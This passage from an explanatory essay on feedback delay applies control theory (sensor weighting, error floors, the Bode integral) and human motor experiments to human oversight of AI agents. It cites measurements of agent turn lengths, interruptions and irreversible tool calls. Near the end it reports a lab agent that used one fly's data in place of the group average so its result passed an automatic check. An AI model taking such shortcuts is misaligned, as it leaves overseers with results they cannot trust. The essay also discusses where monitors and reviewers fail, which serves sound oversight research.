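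Mohamed Thangal and colleagues suggest that the best mix of strategies depends on size. Small animals can rely on feedforward control because their limbs are heavily damped, so a slightly wrong command causes little overshoot. Large limbs swing more freely and need more correction. Large animals also lose a smaller share of their response time at the connections between nerve cells, which may leave room for the extra processing that prediction requires. These suggestions still need testing in live animals.

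### How much weight a late sense deserves

Each model animal had a single delay. Real animals have several senses that differ in speed and accuracy, so the nervous system must set how much it relies on each. When readings are simultaneous, the best rule is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance. A late reading should get less weight than that, because the state has changed since the sensor measured it.

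Suppose a position drifts at random, adding a variance of 1 at each step. A fast sensor has a delay of 1 step and a noise variance of 4. A slow sensor has a delay of 10 steps and a noise variance of 1. If neither sensor had a delay, the slow one would get 4 / (4 + 1) = 80 percent of the weight.

With the delays, the slow reading describes the position 9 steps before the fast one. Those 9 steps of drift raise its effective variance from 1 to 10, and its weight falls to 4 / (4 + 10) = 29 percent. The last step of drift came after both readings and affects them equally, so it does not change the weights. In general,

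weight of the slow sensor = V_fast / (V_fast + V_slow + n·W)

where V is the noise variance of each sensor, W is the variance that drift adds at each step, and n is the difference between the delays.

This calculation uses a single reading from each sensor. With a continuous stream from both, the slow sensor matters far less, because by the time its reading of a given moment arrives, the controller already has the fast sensor's readings of that moment and the next nine. A Kalman filter that uses both streams gives the slow sensor only about 1 percent of the total weight.

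The slow sensor keeps most of its weight if the state hardly changes. If each step of drift adds a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, a single slow reading gets a weight of 79 percent. The slow sensor is also needed for anything the fast sensor cannot measure.

### Vision and body sense

Vision gives more accurate information about the hand than proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement based on receptors in the muscles and skin. But proprioception is faster. If the nervous system allows for delay, it should rely mainly on proprioception just after something pushes the arm, even when the person can see the hand.

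In *Dynamic Multisensory Integration*, Crevecoeur, Munoz and Scott (2016) found that people's estimates of hand motion relied almost exclusively on feedback from the limb. As Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp describe the method, participants held a finger on a dot until either a push moved the arm or a cursor representing the hand moved as though the arm had moved. The researchers used eye movements to track where people thought their hand was. The eyes moved sooner after a push than when only the cursor moved, and showing the cursor during the push made little difference.

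Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp offer another explanation for the same eye movements. The brain may at first keep a separate estimate for each sense, start correcting as soon as any one sense detects an error, and combine the estimates only later. They also cite an experiment on finger movements in which muscle receptors shaped the response from about 60 ms, and touch receptors in the skin only from about 90 ms.

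The two explanations predict different responses when both senses detect the same error. If the early estimates are separate, the response to both together should at first equal the sum of the responses to each alone. If the brain combines the senses in a single estimate, the response should be smaller than the sum, because vision mostly duplicates information the brain already has from proprioception.

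Kasuga, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Integration of proprioceptive and visual feedback during online control of reaching*, using an optimal feedback model with delays of 50 ms for proprioception and 90 ms for vision. The model's noise levels would give vision 70 percent of the weight if both senses were equally fast. Between 140 and 180 ms after a push, the model's average correction was 7.09 newtons without vision and 7.04 with it. Adding the separate responses to proprioception and vision would have given 7.62.

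Thirteen people then reached for a target 20 cm away. On some trials a robot pushed the arm about 5 cm off course, with or without a cursor showing the hand's position. On others only the cursor moved off course. The researchers subtracted the muscle response without the cursor from the response with it to find what vision contributed during a push. They compared this difference with the response to the cursor shift alone, scaled down because the cursor had moved faster than a pushed hand.

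Between 140 and 180 ms, vision contributed less when a push stretched the muscle than it did without a push. This was true of all four muscles and fits the single-estimate model. The evidence from 90 to 130 ms is much weaker, with a significant difference in only two of eight comparisons. The rival explanation makes its distinctive prediction about this earlier period, but the single-estimate model predicted a difference of only about 2 percent there, so the experiment could hardly have distinguished between the two.

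Vision made people's undisturbed reaches less variable toward the end, as the model predicted. It did not do so after a push, which is another departure from the model.

Keyser, Medendorp and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Late integration of vision and proprioception during perturbed reaches*. They vibrated arm muscles to create the illusion that the limb had moved, and shifted the cursor in the same direction or the opposite one. People responded to the cursor shift about 100 ms later than to the vibration, and whether the two signals agreed affected their response only about 100 ms after that. If both signals fed a single estimate, a conflict should affect the response as soon as the slower signal arrives, so the delay suggests that the two are processed separately at first. On both accounts, though, the fastest sense drives the first correction.

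### When vision contradicts the body

The brain seems to use vision during a push, even though its response to vision is small. Kasuga and colleagues tested this with 12 people by moving the cursor in the opposite direction to the pushed hand. From about 200 ms after the push, people moved their hands differently, and they let the hand drift farther off course to bring the cursor to the target.

A Kalman filter would show the same difference between the two cases, because it responds only to the unexpected part of a reading. When the cursor follows the hand, proprioception has already updated the estimate, so the late visual reading adds little information. The visual reading is unexpected when the cursor moves the opposite way, and only vision can show where the cursor is.

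In *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching*, Hoffmann and Crevecoeur (2024) varied how reliable the visual information was. Sixteen people made 20 cm reaches while a robot pushed the hand sideways with a force of 9 newtons. Partway through, a display showed the hand's position for 100 ms as a single dot, as a cloud of 25 dots with a spread of 1 or 2 cm, or not at all. On half the trials, the displayed position was 2 cm to the left or right of the true position. The researchers measured how much of this false shift people corrected.

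At 150 ms, vision had no measurable effect on hand position. By 500 ms it had a clear effect, which was smaller when the dots were more spread out. With the single dot, people eventually corrected between half and three quarters of the shift.

Vision had more influence at first in fast reaches than in slow ones, although a hurried movement would seem to leave less time for a delayed sense to act. The difference had disappeared by 900 ms. Hoffmann and Crevecoeur attribute the early difference to the control gain: urgency increased the response to every estimated error, whichever sense had detected it. Their evidence is that people also resisted the push itself more strongly when they had to move fast.

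In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the display for 170 ms during slow reaches. They corrected more of the shift than the first group had, which suggests that the brain keeps accumulating visual evidence during a movement. Neither experiment tests whether the brain gives a sense less weight when it is late, because both varied the reliability of vision and the viewing time but not the visual delay. The model left out that delay, which may be why the simulated hand reacted to the shift after about 100 ms, while people's hands took about 300 ms.

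### Steering with and without felt motion

The advantage of a fast sense also appears in continuous control. In *Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control* (Liu, Cooke and colleagues, 2025), 22 people used a steering wheel to keep a cartoon car in the middle of a road. An unpredictable mixture of slow and fast sideways movements, from 0.1 to 1.93 cycles per second, pushed the car off course. In one condition the participant's seat moved with the car, so they felt the motion as well as saw it, and in the other the seat stayed still.

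The car's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the center was 0.08 m when people could feel the motion and 0.13 m when they could only see it. Performance did not improve over the ten trials in either condition. People countered the slowest movements well in both conditions, but their corrections to the faster movements were weaker and later when they could not feel the motion.

The difference in error does not prove that delay was the cause, because an additional sense might help even if it were no faster. Liu and colleagues used an optimal feedback model to separate the effect of delay from that of having an extra sense. They assumed delays of about 120 ms for vision and 10 ms for the inner ear and the other senses that detect acceleration. Changing the visual delay in the simulations shifted the timing of corrections when vision was the only source, but had less effect when the model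 also received signals from the faster senses.

The 10 ms covers only the time until the signal is available. Arm corrections based on the inner ear take far longer, as the first section noted. Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp argue that slow sensors cannot explain this, because the eyes respond to head movement in under 15 ms.

The model matched the timing of corrections fairly well when people had vision alone, but less well when they combined vision with felt motion. To fit the data, Liu and colleagues also had to assume that people were more reluctant to exert effort in the vision-only condition. Some of the difference in performance between the conditions may therefore come from how hard people steered rather than how soon they sensed the error.

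Vision remained necessary throughout. Felt acceleration shows that the car is being thrown sideways, but only vision shows where the road is.

### Adding delay to a balancing task

In *Feedback Delay Changes the Control of an Inverted Pendulum* (2019), Franklin, Česonis and colleagues had six participants keep a pole upright on a simulated cart by moving the cart from side to side with a robot's handle. The cart responded to the hand immediately, but the researchers added a delay of 25, 50 or 75 ms to its movement on the screen and the force on the handle. The pole was between 0.5 and 4 m long. Each person made 540 attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the pole stayed up for 5 seconds.

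Longer delays lowered people's balancing scores for every pole length. The scores depended on how long people kept the pole up and how upright it stayed. People dropped the shorter poles sooner. They kept the 2 m and 4 m poles up for just as long, but these swayed more.

As the delay grew, people also made less frequent but larger corrections, and the pole changed direction less often but swung faster and through wider angles. Larger corrections are compatible with the rule that a longer delay calls for a lower gain, because the size of a correction depends on the error as well as the gain, and a falling pole's error grows while the person waits. Franklin and colleagues suggest that delay made people less certain about the pole and may have shifted control from rapid visual responses to slower voluntary ones, but they did not test this explanation.

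The experiment is small, and the main sessions had no condition without added delay. The analysis of corrections used only successful trials, which at the longest delay may overrepresent moments when people happened to be coping well. The pattern therefore describes successful balancing better than it explains the failures.

### A late reviewer's information

None of these experiments involved AI, but the two-sensor calculation suggests how to weigh a reviewer's information when it is accurate but old. Suppose a reviewer has carefully worked out what an agent's files looked like an hour ago, while an automatic monitor gives a cruder picture of the files now. If the agent has changed the files a great deal since then, the next correction should rely more on the monitor than on the reviewer.

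This holds only if the monitor measures the same thing. A monitor that counts failed tests cannot detect that the agent has misread the request, just as a person cannot locate the road from felt acceleration. Without a monitor, the reviewer's information is all there is, however late it comes.

A late report can still be valuable if it is surprising. The Kalman estimate suggests comparing it with what the monitor recorded for the same moment, not with the present state. The report adds little if the two agree, but if they disagree about a file that both examined, the monitor may have a fault that still distorts its current readings.

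Late information also loses less of its value when it describes something that changes slowly. A working file may change every second while the purpose of the task stays the same for weeks. If a reviewer takes an hour to decide that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, that judgment is still almost as useful as it would have been immediately, even if every file has changed in the meantime.

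## How much error can a late correction remove?

The cost of a delay depends on what errors do while the correction is on its way. An error may fade without help, stay as it is or grow. The one-number plant from the earlier examples covers all of these cases if each step multiplies the old error by a growth factor a:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

With a = 0.9, an uncorrected error shrinks by 10 percent at each step. With a = 1 it stays the same size, and with a = 1.1 it doubles in a little over seven steps. For example, an AI agent might leave behind a temporary file, an error that fades because a nightly cleanup deletes the file. If the agent copies a wrong figure into every new document it writes, the error grows.

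### The error floor

Suppose the controller has every advantage except speed. It knows a exactly, its sensor has no noise, it remembers all its commands, and it can send commands of any size. But when it chooses u(t), the latest state it knows is x(t − d). Applying the plant equation d + 1 times gives the next state in terms of that old one:

x(t + 1) = a^(d+1)·x(t − d) + [u(t) + a·u(t − 1) + … + a^d·u(t − d)] + [w(t) + a·w(t − 1) + … + a^d·w(t − d)]

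The controller knows the old state and its own earlier commands, so it can choose u(t) to cancel their effects. It can do nothing about the disturbances in the last bracket. All d + 1 of them struck after the state it last saw, and they are independent of everything it knows. If W is the variance of one disturbance, the smallest possible variance of the error is

W·(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d))

This is the error floor. Even a controller with no delay has a floor of W, because each new disturbance arrives after the controller has sent its command.

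Following a single disturbance of size 1 gives the same formula. The disturbance produces errors of 1, a, a² and so on up to a^d before the first correction takes effect, and the floor is the sum of their squares.

The table gives the floor for disturbances with a variance of 1.

| Delay in steps | Errors fade (a = 0.9) | Errors persist (a = 1) | Errors grow (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
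| 5 | 3.8 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 11 | 34 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 21 | 256 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 41 | 11,800 |

When errors fade, a late controller makes little difference. Without correction, the variance would settle at 5.3, and a perfect controller that acts ten steps late removes only about a tenth of it. When errors persist or grow, the uncorrected variance rises without limit, so even a very late correction is far better than none. But for growing errors, even the smallest achievable error soon becomes intolerable as the delay increases. At a = 1.1, the typical error is nearly six times the size of a typical disturbance with a delay of 10 steps, and 16 times the size with a delay of 20.

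*Age-of-Information vs. Value-of-Information Scheduling for Cellular Networked Control Systems* (Ayan, Vilgelm and colleagues, 2019) derives the same sum for machines that receive sensor readings over a shared wireless network. The network could not carry every reading at once, so a scheduler had to choose which machine got an update. In the paper's simulations, sending the readings that would remove the most uncertainty worked better than keeping all the machines' information equally fresh.

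A reviewer who supervises several agents faces a similar choice. In the table, an agent whose errors fade has a variance of 5.2 when the reviewer's information is 20 steps late. An agent whose errors grow by 10 percent a step has a variance of 34 when the information is only 10 steps late, so the reviewer should look at it first, even though the information about the other agent is older. Whether real agents' errors grow is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

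### The limit on simple corrections

Reaching the floor takes prediction. Many controllers just respond to the last error they saw, in proportion to its size, as though it were current. In continuous time, a loop of this kind follows

dx/dt = λ·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

where λ is the rate at which an uncorrected error grows and k is the gain.

A gain below λ is too weak, because the error grows faster than the correction shrinks it. A gain that is too high makes the loop overshoot, and each swing is larger than the last. At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, the error oscillates at a constant size. Putting an oscillation of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions:

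k·cos(ωτ) = λ

k·sin(ωτ) = ω

Together they imply that tan(ωτ) = ω/λ, which rearranges to

λτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ)

For any angle between zero and a quarter turn, the tangent is larger than the angle, so the right-hand side is below 1. Every gain large enough to exceed the error's growth rate therefore fails at some delay shorter than 1/λ, and no gain stabilizes the system once λτ reaches 1. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) uses this plant as its example of a system that no such feedback can stabilize if the delay is too long.

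The limit 1/λ equals about 1.44 doubling times. If an error doubles every minute, a proportional correction cannot control it when the delay is about 87 seconds or more. The loop becomes fragile well before that point, because the range of gains that work keeps narrowing:

| Delay | λτ | Gains that work, as multiples of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 0.5 | 1 to 2.54 |
| 78 seconds | 0.9 | 1 to 1.17 |
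| 87 seconds or more | 1 or more | None |

At 78 seconds, a controller that aims for the middle of the range can misjudge the strength of its corrections by only about 8 percent.

Errors that merely accumulate have a growth rate of zero, so a gentle enough correction can always control them. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) shows that the gain must lie between 0 and π/(2τ), where τ is the delay. Doubling the delay therefore halves the highest safe gain. A gain of about 0.74/τ minimizes the variance, but the variance is still 53 percent higher than it would be with a perfect predictor.

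### What prediction can and cannot repair

A predictor with an exact forward model can act as though there were no delay, so any gain above λ stabilizes the plant and the limit of λτ = 1 no longer applies.

The error floor remains. In continuous time it is

W·(e^(2λτ) − 1) / (2λ)

where W is now the variance that disturbances add per second. Once the delay is longer than a doubling time or so, each further doubling time roughly quadruples the variance and doubles the typical error. If errors double every minute and corrections take five minutes, the variance is almost 150 times what the same disturbances would produce if they only accumulated.

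The amplification of measurement noise has a similar lower limit. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that with any linear controller, the loop must amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least e^(λτ). They take the human delay to be about 0.3 seconds. Their formula then gives a factor of at least 2.6 for a stick whose mass sits 1 m above the hand. The factor rises to at least 6.7 when the mass is 25 cm above the hand, because a shorter stick falls faster.

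A poor choice of what to watch can increase error even more than the delay does. Leong and Doyle note that balancing a stick becomes much harder for someone who looks at a low point on it and cannot see the rest. For the 1 m stick, looking only at the midpoint raises the minimum amplification from 2.6 to about 16. At certain swing speeds, the midpoint barely moves while the rest of the stick does. A reviewer who watches a poorly chosen indicator may have the same difficulty with an agent, and faster reviews would only partly help.

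A predictor also needs an accurate estimate of how long its corrections will take. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) examines a plant with λτ equal to 1, just beyond the reach of simple corrections. A predictor stabilizes this plant as long as the actual delay stays close to the assumed one. With a gain of twice the growth rate, the paper's equation puts the allowable delay between about 81 and 120 percent of the assumed delay. In the example of errors that double every minute, a predictor designed for 87 seconds works only if its corrections consistently take between about 70 and 104 seconds. A correction that arrives too early can also do harm, because it allows for growth that has not happened yet. If the delay keeps fluctuating, the proven safe range is only about 10 percent either way.

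### How people fare against the limit

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966) measured this limit in people in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*. Participants tried to stabilize a simple unstable system while its growth rate rose steadily, until they lost control. The growth rate at that moment depended mainly on the person's effective delay.

In *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, Allen and Jex gave the same task to four men sealed in a mock space station for three months. Each man pressed on a control stick to keep a horizontal line in the middle of a screen. Any deviation of the line caused further deviation, like the error in the equation above. The natural unsteadiness of the hand was enough to set the line moving, so the experimenters did not need to add a disturbance.

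The men lost control when the growth rate roughly equaled the inverse of their delay, which is the λτ = 1 limit. A person with a delay of 0.2 seconds would fail at a growth rate of about 5 per second, when the deviation doubles every 0.14 seconds. Allen and Jex estimated each man's delay separately, from steadier tracking tasks, and found that its inverse correlated at 0.86 with the score. The typical scatter in the scores was only 7 percent.

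These data come from only four men, but their results closely matched earlier ones from professional pilots. The men had practiced for weeks, so inexperience cannot explain where they lost control. According to Allen and Jex, a person doing this task acts as a simple gain with a time delay, the kind of controller the limit applies to. In a harder version, the men also had to respond to how fast the line was moving. The extra mental processing lengthened their delay, and they lost control at lower growth rates.

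Balancing a stick is a more familiar test. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest length that delayed feedback can keep upright:

L = (3/4)·g·τ²

where g is the acceleration of gravity. A delay of 0.2 seconds gives 29 cm, and a delay of 0.4 seconds gives 118 cm. In terms of growth rate, the condition is that λτ must stay below √2, or about 1.41. This is more generous than the limit of 1 because the formula assumes that the person responds to the stick's speed as well as its angle. Speed shows where the stick is heading, so it works as a crude prediction.

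Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula with 27 people who balanced a virtual stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. The equipment had a delay of about 122 ms, and the researchers added more in steps of 50 ms. The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as predicted, but it was longer than the formula's minimum.

Small errors in the strength of the corrections can account for the difference. In one of the paper's examples, a perfectly tuned controller could balance a 0.71 m stick, while one whose response to the angle might be off by 10 percent needed a 1.67 m stick. From the measured lengths, Kovacs and colleagues estimated that people's responses to the angle were off by at most 14 percent on average, if that was the only source of error. All the participants were beginners on their first day, so practice might narrow the gap.

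People could escape the limit if they predicted perfectly. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) looked for signs of prediction in 31 people who balanced a 90 cm stick on a cart. They compared the recorded movements with simulations of two controllers, one that used delayed readings directly and one that predicted the present state. The controller without prediction fitted better, both for the 25 people with one day of practice and for the six with many days.

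People may still be able to predict, despite this result. With the 230 ms delay that Nagy and colleagues used in their stability analysis, the shortest stick that delayed feedback can balance is about 39 cm long, so a 90 cm stick did not require prediction. They also cite an earlier study in which experts balancing a stick on a fingertip did seem to predict. They suggest that people predict when their senses supply too little information, as when the stick tips toward or away from the eyes and its angle is hard to see.

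### The Bode integral

Engineers face the same limits when they build machines that are faster and more precise than people. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) explained these limits with a formula that Hendrik Bode had discovered decades earlier.

A loop's sensitivity is the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, so feedback halves the error at a sensitivity of 0.5 and doubles it at 2. Sensitivity depends on how fast the error fluctuates, so engineers plot it against frequency. In Bode's formula, the logarithm of sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total. This is zero for a stable plant and π times the growth rate for an unstable one, or π times the sum of the growth rates if there are several. No linear controller can change the total, as long as the plant and the controller both respond weakly to very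 fast signals, as real ones do.

Reducing error at one frequency therefore increases it at another. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. This quantity is larger when the plant is unstable.

In a stable process, late corrections can reduce slowly changing errors but increase rapidly changing ones. Suppose a reviewer reads each batch of an agent's work and adjusts the instructions to cancel the error found in it, starting with the next batch. If the agent is always wrong by the same amount, the error disappears after one batch. If its errors alternate between +1 and −1, each adjustment pushes the next batch further in the direction it was already wrong, and the errors double. Errors that cycle over more than six batches become smaller, and those with shorter cycles become larger. If each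 batch's error is independent of the last, the adjustments double the variance, so the reviewer would do better to leave the instructions alone.

Real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, and all the error amplification has to fit below it. Without this limit, a designer could in principle spread the amplification thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. A long delay has a similar effect because it prevents the loop from responding accurately to fast changes.

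Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed to gain efficiency, which made it violently unstable at lower speeds. A change in pitch could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Computers had to stabilize the aircraft because flying it by hand would have been too difficult, which Stein compares to balancing a one-foot stick. According to Stein, the available bandwidth was 40 radians per second, and the aircraft needed good control at frequencies up to 3 radians per second.

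With a growth rate p, a bandwidth Ωₐ and a range of good control up to Ω₁, the lowest possible peak in sensitivity is

e^((π·p + Ω₁) / Ωₐ)

The X-29's numbers give about 1.7, so at some frequencies the controls had to make errors at least 70 percent larger than they would be without feedback. The military standard required a phase margin of 45 degrees, which measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Stein's best design reached 35. Several teams had argued for years about why their designs fell short, but they could have used this short calculation to learn that no design would meet the standard. The X-29 flew under a waiver and finished its 374 test flights without an accident. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

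Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, later checked this analysis at NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. Grauer confirmed Bode's formula and the figure of 40, but found that the figure came mainly from the actuators that moved the control surfaces, together with the control software, which had raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40. Stein had wrongly attributed the figure to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computer. Better software can therefore relax a limit that Stein treated as fixed by the hardware. When Grauer applied the method to a newer aircraft, the X-59, it was too imprecise to predict how robust the controls would be. Bode's total is exact, but choosing the bandwidth for the calculation takes some judgment.

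### Errors too large to correct

All these results assume that corrections can be any size, but real controllers can only make corrections up to some limit. Suppose that errors grow by 10 percent a step and that no correction can exceed 1. An error of 10 would grow by 1 in the next step, so the largest possible correction only holds it steady. A larger error will keep growing whatever the controller does.

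Delay reduces the size of disturbance the controller can recover from. With no delay, it can recover from any single disturbance smaller than 10. With a delay of ten steps, a disturbance grows by a factor of 2.6 before the first command takes effect, so the controller can recover only from one that starts smaller than about 3.9.

Stein regards the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as a failure of this kind. At low power, more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to climb, the control system drove the available rods in at their maximum speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect. Stein estimates that the power grew at 1.5 to 2 per second, about as fast as a 3 m stick falls, and a person can easily balance a stick that long. The instability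 was modest, but the reactor was lost because the controls were too weak by the time they acted.

### Actions that no correction can undo

The controller has no authority over some actions once they are done. An agent cannot unsend an email or take back a password it has published, so the controller can only prevent such actions. The linear model does not cover them because it assumes that a suitable command can reverse any error.

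Delay still matters because some steps can't be undone. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions, and a reviewer notices and stops it one delay later. The reviewer can undo only the reversible steps, so the risk depends on how likely the agent is to take an irreversible one within that delay.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) roughly estimates how common such steps are. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public developer interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a program. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

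If every call had the same 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible call among n would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)^n

Over 100 calls, this gives a 55 percent chance of at least one irreversible call, with 0.8 expected. Over 1,000 calls, the chance is 99.97 percent, with eight expected. Most of these calls would do no harm, since people often want an agent to do irreversible things such as sending an email. If one irreversible call in a hundred were harmful, the chance of at least one harmful call would be 0.8 percent over 100 calls and 7.7 percent over 1,000.

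The risk of an irreversible call rises roughly in proportion to the delay as long as the risk is small, whereas the error floor for growing errors rises exponentially with the delay. Cutting the delay from 100 calls to five would reduce the chance of an irreversible call from 55 to 4 percent. Holding back 95 percent of irreversible calls for approval would have the same effect without shortening the delay.

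The calls are not independent, because irreversible ones cluster in certain tasks. An agent that answers customers may send dozens of emails, while one that edits code on a test machine may do nothing irreversible all day. Suppose one call in ten is irreversible in 8 percent of tasks, and none are in the other 92 percent. The average rate is still 0.8 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen task includes an irreversible call among its first 100 falls from 55 percent to 8 percent. For the risky tasks, it is almost 100 percent. An overseer therefore needs the rate for the current task rather than the average.

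The sample is not typical of every use either. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test and revert changes. Tasks with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file, count for more than tasks with few. Some calls that looked risky were probably tests with no real consequences. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude, an AI model, classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data.

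The figure may also leave out some irreversible harm, because Anthropic could not link separate calls into complete sessions and had to judge each one in isolation. If an agent deletes a file in one call and its backup in another, the data is gone, but each call could be judged reversible on the assumption that the other copy still exists.

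## How long is the delay in human oversight, and is it bounded?

The delay in an oversight loop has five parts. Someone or something must detect the error, and a person must then turn to it, understand it and decide what to do. Finally, the correction must take effect. Unlike the stages of a reflex, each part can last anywhere from seconds to months.

| Part | What happens | What can lengthen it |
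|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor or a person registers the error | Nobody is looking, or the error resembles normal work |
| Attention | A reviewer turns to it | Other alerts, other work, sleep |
| Understanding | The reviewer works out what the agent did | Long or scattered records |
| Decision | The reviewer chooses whether and how to intervene | Trust that the agent will recover, or the cost of stopping it |
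| Execution | The correction reaches the agent and whatever it has changed | Slow networks, or repairs that need a team |

The total delay is the sum of its parts, so the longest part matters most. If detection takes an hour and each of the other parts takes a minute, a reviewer who decides twice as fast saves 30 seconds out of 64 minutes.

### How long agents run between checks

Anthropic has measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn, which ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined.

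A user who looks only at the end of each turn cannot detect an error before then. Rare long turns add more to this delay than their number suggests. Suppose that 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, and that an error is equally likely at any moment. The long turn takes up 6 percent of the agent's working time, so it contains 6 percent of the errors, and those wait 22 minutes on average for the turn to end. In general, for turns of length L,

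average wait = (average of L²) / (2 × average of L)

Without the long turn, the average wait would be about 22 seconds. With it, the average is 98 seconds.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If a 45-second turn contains 10 actions, the agent acts every 4.5 seconds and would take about 27 actions in the two minutes a person might need to notice and stop an error. This estimate is rough because it combines a median duration with an average number of actions.

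Users can also interrupt the agent during a turn. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving individual actions in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for users with fewer than 50 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users shift from preventing errors to correcting them as they gain experience, and the agent keeps acting during the delay before they step in.

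People also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, so the interruption rate does not measure how often they catch errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures also leave out how long an error had existed before the user stepped in, which is the delay that matters for control.

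Sometimes the agent stops itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In about 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before an action. The person doesn't have to detect a problem that the agent asks about, but this helps only with problems the agent recognizes.

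These turn and interruption figures all come from sessions that involved a person. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity, from its later study. On the company's developer interface, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for highly complex ones. Complex work therefore seems to get less human involvement, although some customers may review it later in ways Anthropic cannot observe.

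### How long it takes to understand the work

In the later study, Claude Code produced an average of 2,400 words per turn. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 10 minutes for that much, while a typical turn lasts 45 seconds. The typical gap between reading time and turn time is probably smaller, because a few very long turns raise the average word count. But much of the output may be code, which takes longer to check than prose takes to read.

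People who knew a lot about the task received about 3,200 words per prompt, while novices received about 600, so the people best able to check the work had the most to check.

Systems with several agents can produce long records even for small jobs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities are farthest apart from west to east, counting only cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read that log to check an answer of two city names.

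Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

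A reviewer who looked only at results would never have found this error, however fast they worked, so the delay would have been unbounded.

A well-chosen signal can make understanding much faster. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. If the two lines did not rise and fall in opposition, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could not reveal every mistake. If an agent moves data between programming languages that start counting at different numbers, zero and one, it can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

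Passi and Singh conclude that developers should show people the signals that reveal a failure while they can still intervene, instead of showing them everything. They argue that timely intervention also depends on knowing what the agent can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Detailed cases from the fieldwork support this, but the researchers did not time any interventions, and the laboratory's team examined runs afterward instead of watching them live.

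### Why people wait after noticing an error

People often notice an error but wait to intervene. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised AI-controlled vehicles in a driving simulator and took over when necessary. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and at other times they saw the vehicle slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

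Zhu and colleagues assume that a supervisor adds up the cost of recent errors and intervenes when the total passes a threshold. A supervisor who is distracted or trusts the system has a higher threshold.

Suppose the supervisor intervenes when the total error over the last 30 steps reaches a threshold of 1. If each step adds an error of 0.1, they intervene after about 10 steps. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay to about 20 steps. If each step adds only 0.03, the total levels off at about 0.9, because old errors drop out of the 30-step window as fast as new ones enter. The supervisor then never intervenes, even though they are watching the whole time and the vehicle is still drifting.

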